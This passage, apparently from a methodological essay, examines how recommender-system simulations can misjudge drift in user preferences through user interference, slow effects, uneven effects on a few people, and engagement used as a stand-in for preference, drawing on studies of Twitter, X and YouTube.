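It is less clear whether politicians respond to the reward. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, studied more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the January 6 attack on the Capitol got substantially more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the issues voters care about most, and those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This is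 partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to a divisive subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because they are accountable to voters.

This is good evidence against assuming that creators supply whatever the ranking rewards. But it only concerns which subjects candidates discuss, and a candidate can keep talking about health care while becoming much ruder about the other party. Candidates also want votes, not just clicks. Someone whose income depends on views has less reason to hold back from posting what the ranking rewards, so a simulation of YouTube would need evidence about YouTubers. Without that evidence, a fixed catalogue avoids adding further guesses and can still isolate what the ranking does with a given supply of posts.

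### Users who don't affect one another

Jiang and colleagues' model has only one user. Other simulations have hundreds or thousands, but their users often influence one another only through the recommender, which learns from everyone's choices, and not by talking, arguing or forwarding videos to friends.

The same omission can bias an experiment. The usual comparison of two groups assumes that one person's treatment has no effect on another person's outcome (the stable unit treatment value assumption). Pappalardo and colleagues warned that experiments with recommenders may violate this assumption.

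Suppose a new feed moves a person's opinion directly by $d$, and everyone also moves by $w$ times the average change across all users, $\bar{x}$. A person with the new feed changes by $d + w\bar{x}$, and a person without it changes by $w\bar{x}$. The difference between them is always $d$. But if the whole platform adopts the feed, the average change solves $\bar{x} = d + w\bar{x}$, which gives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{d}{1-w}.$$

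The experiment on X estimated $d = 0.12$ standard deviations. If $w = 0.5$ and half the platform's users had the new feed, they would move by 0.18 and the others by 0.06. The experiment would measure the difference, 0.12, but giving everyone the feed would move them by 0.24. If people instead react against what others think, so that $w = -0.5$, giving everyone the feed would move them by only 0.08, and the experiment would overstate the effect.

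A few thousand volunteers are too few to change a platform for everyone else, so in a small experiment the treated group has little effect on the control group. But both groups still live among people whose posts and opinions reflect years of algorithmic ranking, and comparing the two groups can't measure that shared influence.

No experiment has measured $w$, but some results suggest that it isn't zero. In the experiment by Stalinski and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic posts themselves. Their friends would then have seen a slightly less toxic feed without taking part in the study. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop of this kind mathematically. Users' behaviour determines how prominently the ranking displays each item to later users, and giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. The model's result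 supports the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size on a real platform.

Simulating users as independent of one another makes the direct effect of recommendations easy to see, but it is a mistake to treat that effect as the total effect.

### Effects that take longer than the study

An experiment lasting weeks can miss most of a slow change, and a simulation calibrated to that experiment and run for the same period will miss it too. In Google's advertising experiments, people's responses moved toward a final level, quickly at first and then more slowly. If opinions follow the same pattern, a seven-week experiment captures about 70% of the final change when half of it happens in four weeks, but about 9% when half takes a year. An estimate of 0.12 standard deviations could then represent a final change of 0.17 or of 1.3.

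The evidence favours the smaller figure, at least for political opinions. People who had already been using X's algorithm answered much like those who had switched to it seven weeks earlier. If the effect took years to build up, the first group should have shown a much larger effect, unless the two groups already differed in other ways. The six-month trial on three platforms also found no sign that effects keep growing.

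These studies examined attitudes in adults, so they provide little evidence about how years of recommendations affect a teenager's taste in music, where even a slow change could matter. Running a simulation for longer doesn't fill this gap, because its later rounds depend on the update rule and there are no measurements to check them against.

### Averages that hide a few people

Simulations often use the same update rule for every user, so they can miss a large effect on a few people, just as an experiment's average can.

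Suppose an experiment assigns 10,000 users to each of two recommenders and then measures everyone's weight on topic A. With the first recommender, the weights average 0.60 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. The second recommender has no effect on 99% of its users. The other 1%, who would also have averaged 0.60, end up at 0.95 and want almost nothing but A. The average effect is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 0.35 = 0.0035.$$

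The 95% margin of error for a comparison of this size is about 0.0042, so the difference would probably not be statistically significant. Detecting it reliably would require nearly 29,000 people in each group.

Counting the people with weights above 0.90 would work much better. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 230 people pass that mark with the first recommender and about 325 with the second. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. The count requires a good measurement of each person's weight, since someone with a weight of 0.75 could easily pick A in nine of ten choices by luck.

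On a platform with 100 million users, an average weight increase of 0.0035 could mean that a million people have drastically narrower tastes. A simulation calibrated to that average would instead raise every user's weight by 0.0035, making the recommender look harmless.

There is some evidence that real effects are this uneven. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a handful of participants accounted for most of the time spent on extremist YouTube channels, although recommendations may not have caused this difference in consumption.

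*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) defends the use of unrealistic users in a way that applies well to simulations of drift. It argues that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, but that researchers can design users who represent extreme cases and see how a recommender treats them. A simulation of a highly suggestible person can show what would happen to her, but only data from real people can show whether she is one user in 100 or one in a million.

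### Clicks that aren't preferences

Most choice models assume that people click on what they like, and a simulator fitted to platform logs treats clicks, replies and viewing time as signs of preference. This can make simulated drift too large or too small.

A simulation that treats engagement as a measure of preference can show drift in the wrong direction or miss it entirely. Suppose a woman replies angrily to one in ten of the hostile political posts in her feed. Over a year she comes to dislike them more and replies to one in five. Even if the simulation corrected for the number of hostile posts in her feed, it would show her taste for them doubling, when she wants them less than before. If she instead came to want more science and fewer arguments but still responded to the arguments as often as ever, the simulation would show no drift.

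*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

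| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The algorithm therefore held people's attention while showing them political tweets they wanted less. Across all subjects, they slightly preferred its choices, so engagement is a bad guide to some preferences and a passable guide to others.

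The study measured each user at only one point in time and asked about feelings right after each tweet, so it can't show whether the anger lasted. Milli and colleagues also note that the algorithm influences the chronological feed by affecting which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so the table may understate the algorithm's effect.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's values with the posts in their X feeds. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024 and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers then calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed)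 to 1 (identical).

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a score of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts scored −0.15 on average, with a clear difference between Democrats (−0.23) and Republicans (−0.04). When the team repeated the study, the score was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but the scores for posts they replied to were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The algorithm could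 therefore show a Democrat more conservative posts because she argues with them.

The study measured a clash of values, and someone can disagree with a post without being angry, so the result may not support 404 Media's description of an algorithm that feeds off ragebait. The evidence on replies is also limited, because the study had only 961 recorded actions from 149 people, which would include about 65 replies.

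A simpler possible explanation is that the algorithm promoted the same values to everybody. The study appears to compare each person's values with a single pattern of promotion, estimated across all participants. That pattern favoured tradition and obedience to rules over caring for others, so it would conflict with Democrats' values more than Republicans' even if the algorithm had learned nothing from their replies. Epstein and colleagues say their proposed loop still needs a causal test.

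Surveys have faults too. People may say they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and economists have long trusted what people choose over what they say. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. A simulation based on stated preferences could therefore count a wish to avoid disagreement as an improvement in taste.

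No single survey question is an obvious replacement for clicks as a measure of preference. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This is weaker evidence against engagement ranking than it seems, because a ranking based only on values ignores people's interests, such as whether they prefer football to chess. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would prioritise, and that they judged a feed as a whole, including its balance of views. Someone's preferred mix of posts could therefore change between January and December even if they would pick the same posts from a fixed menu in both months.
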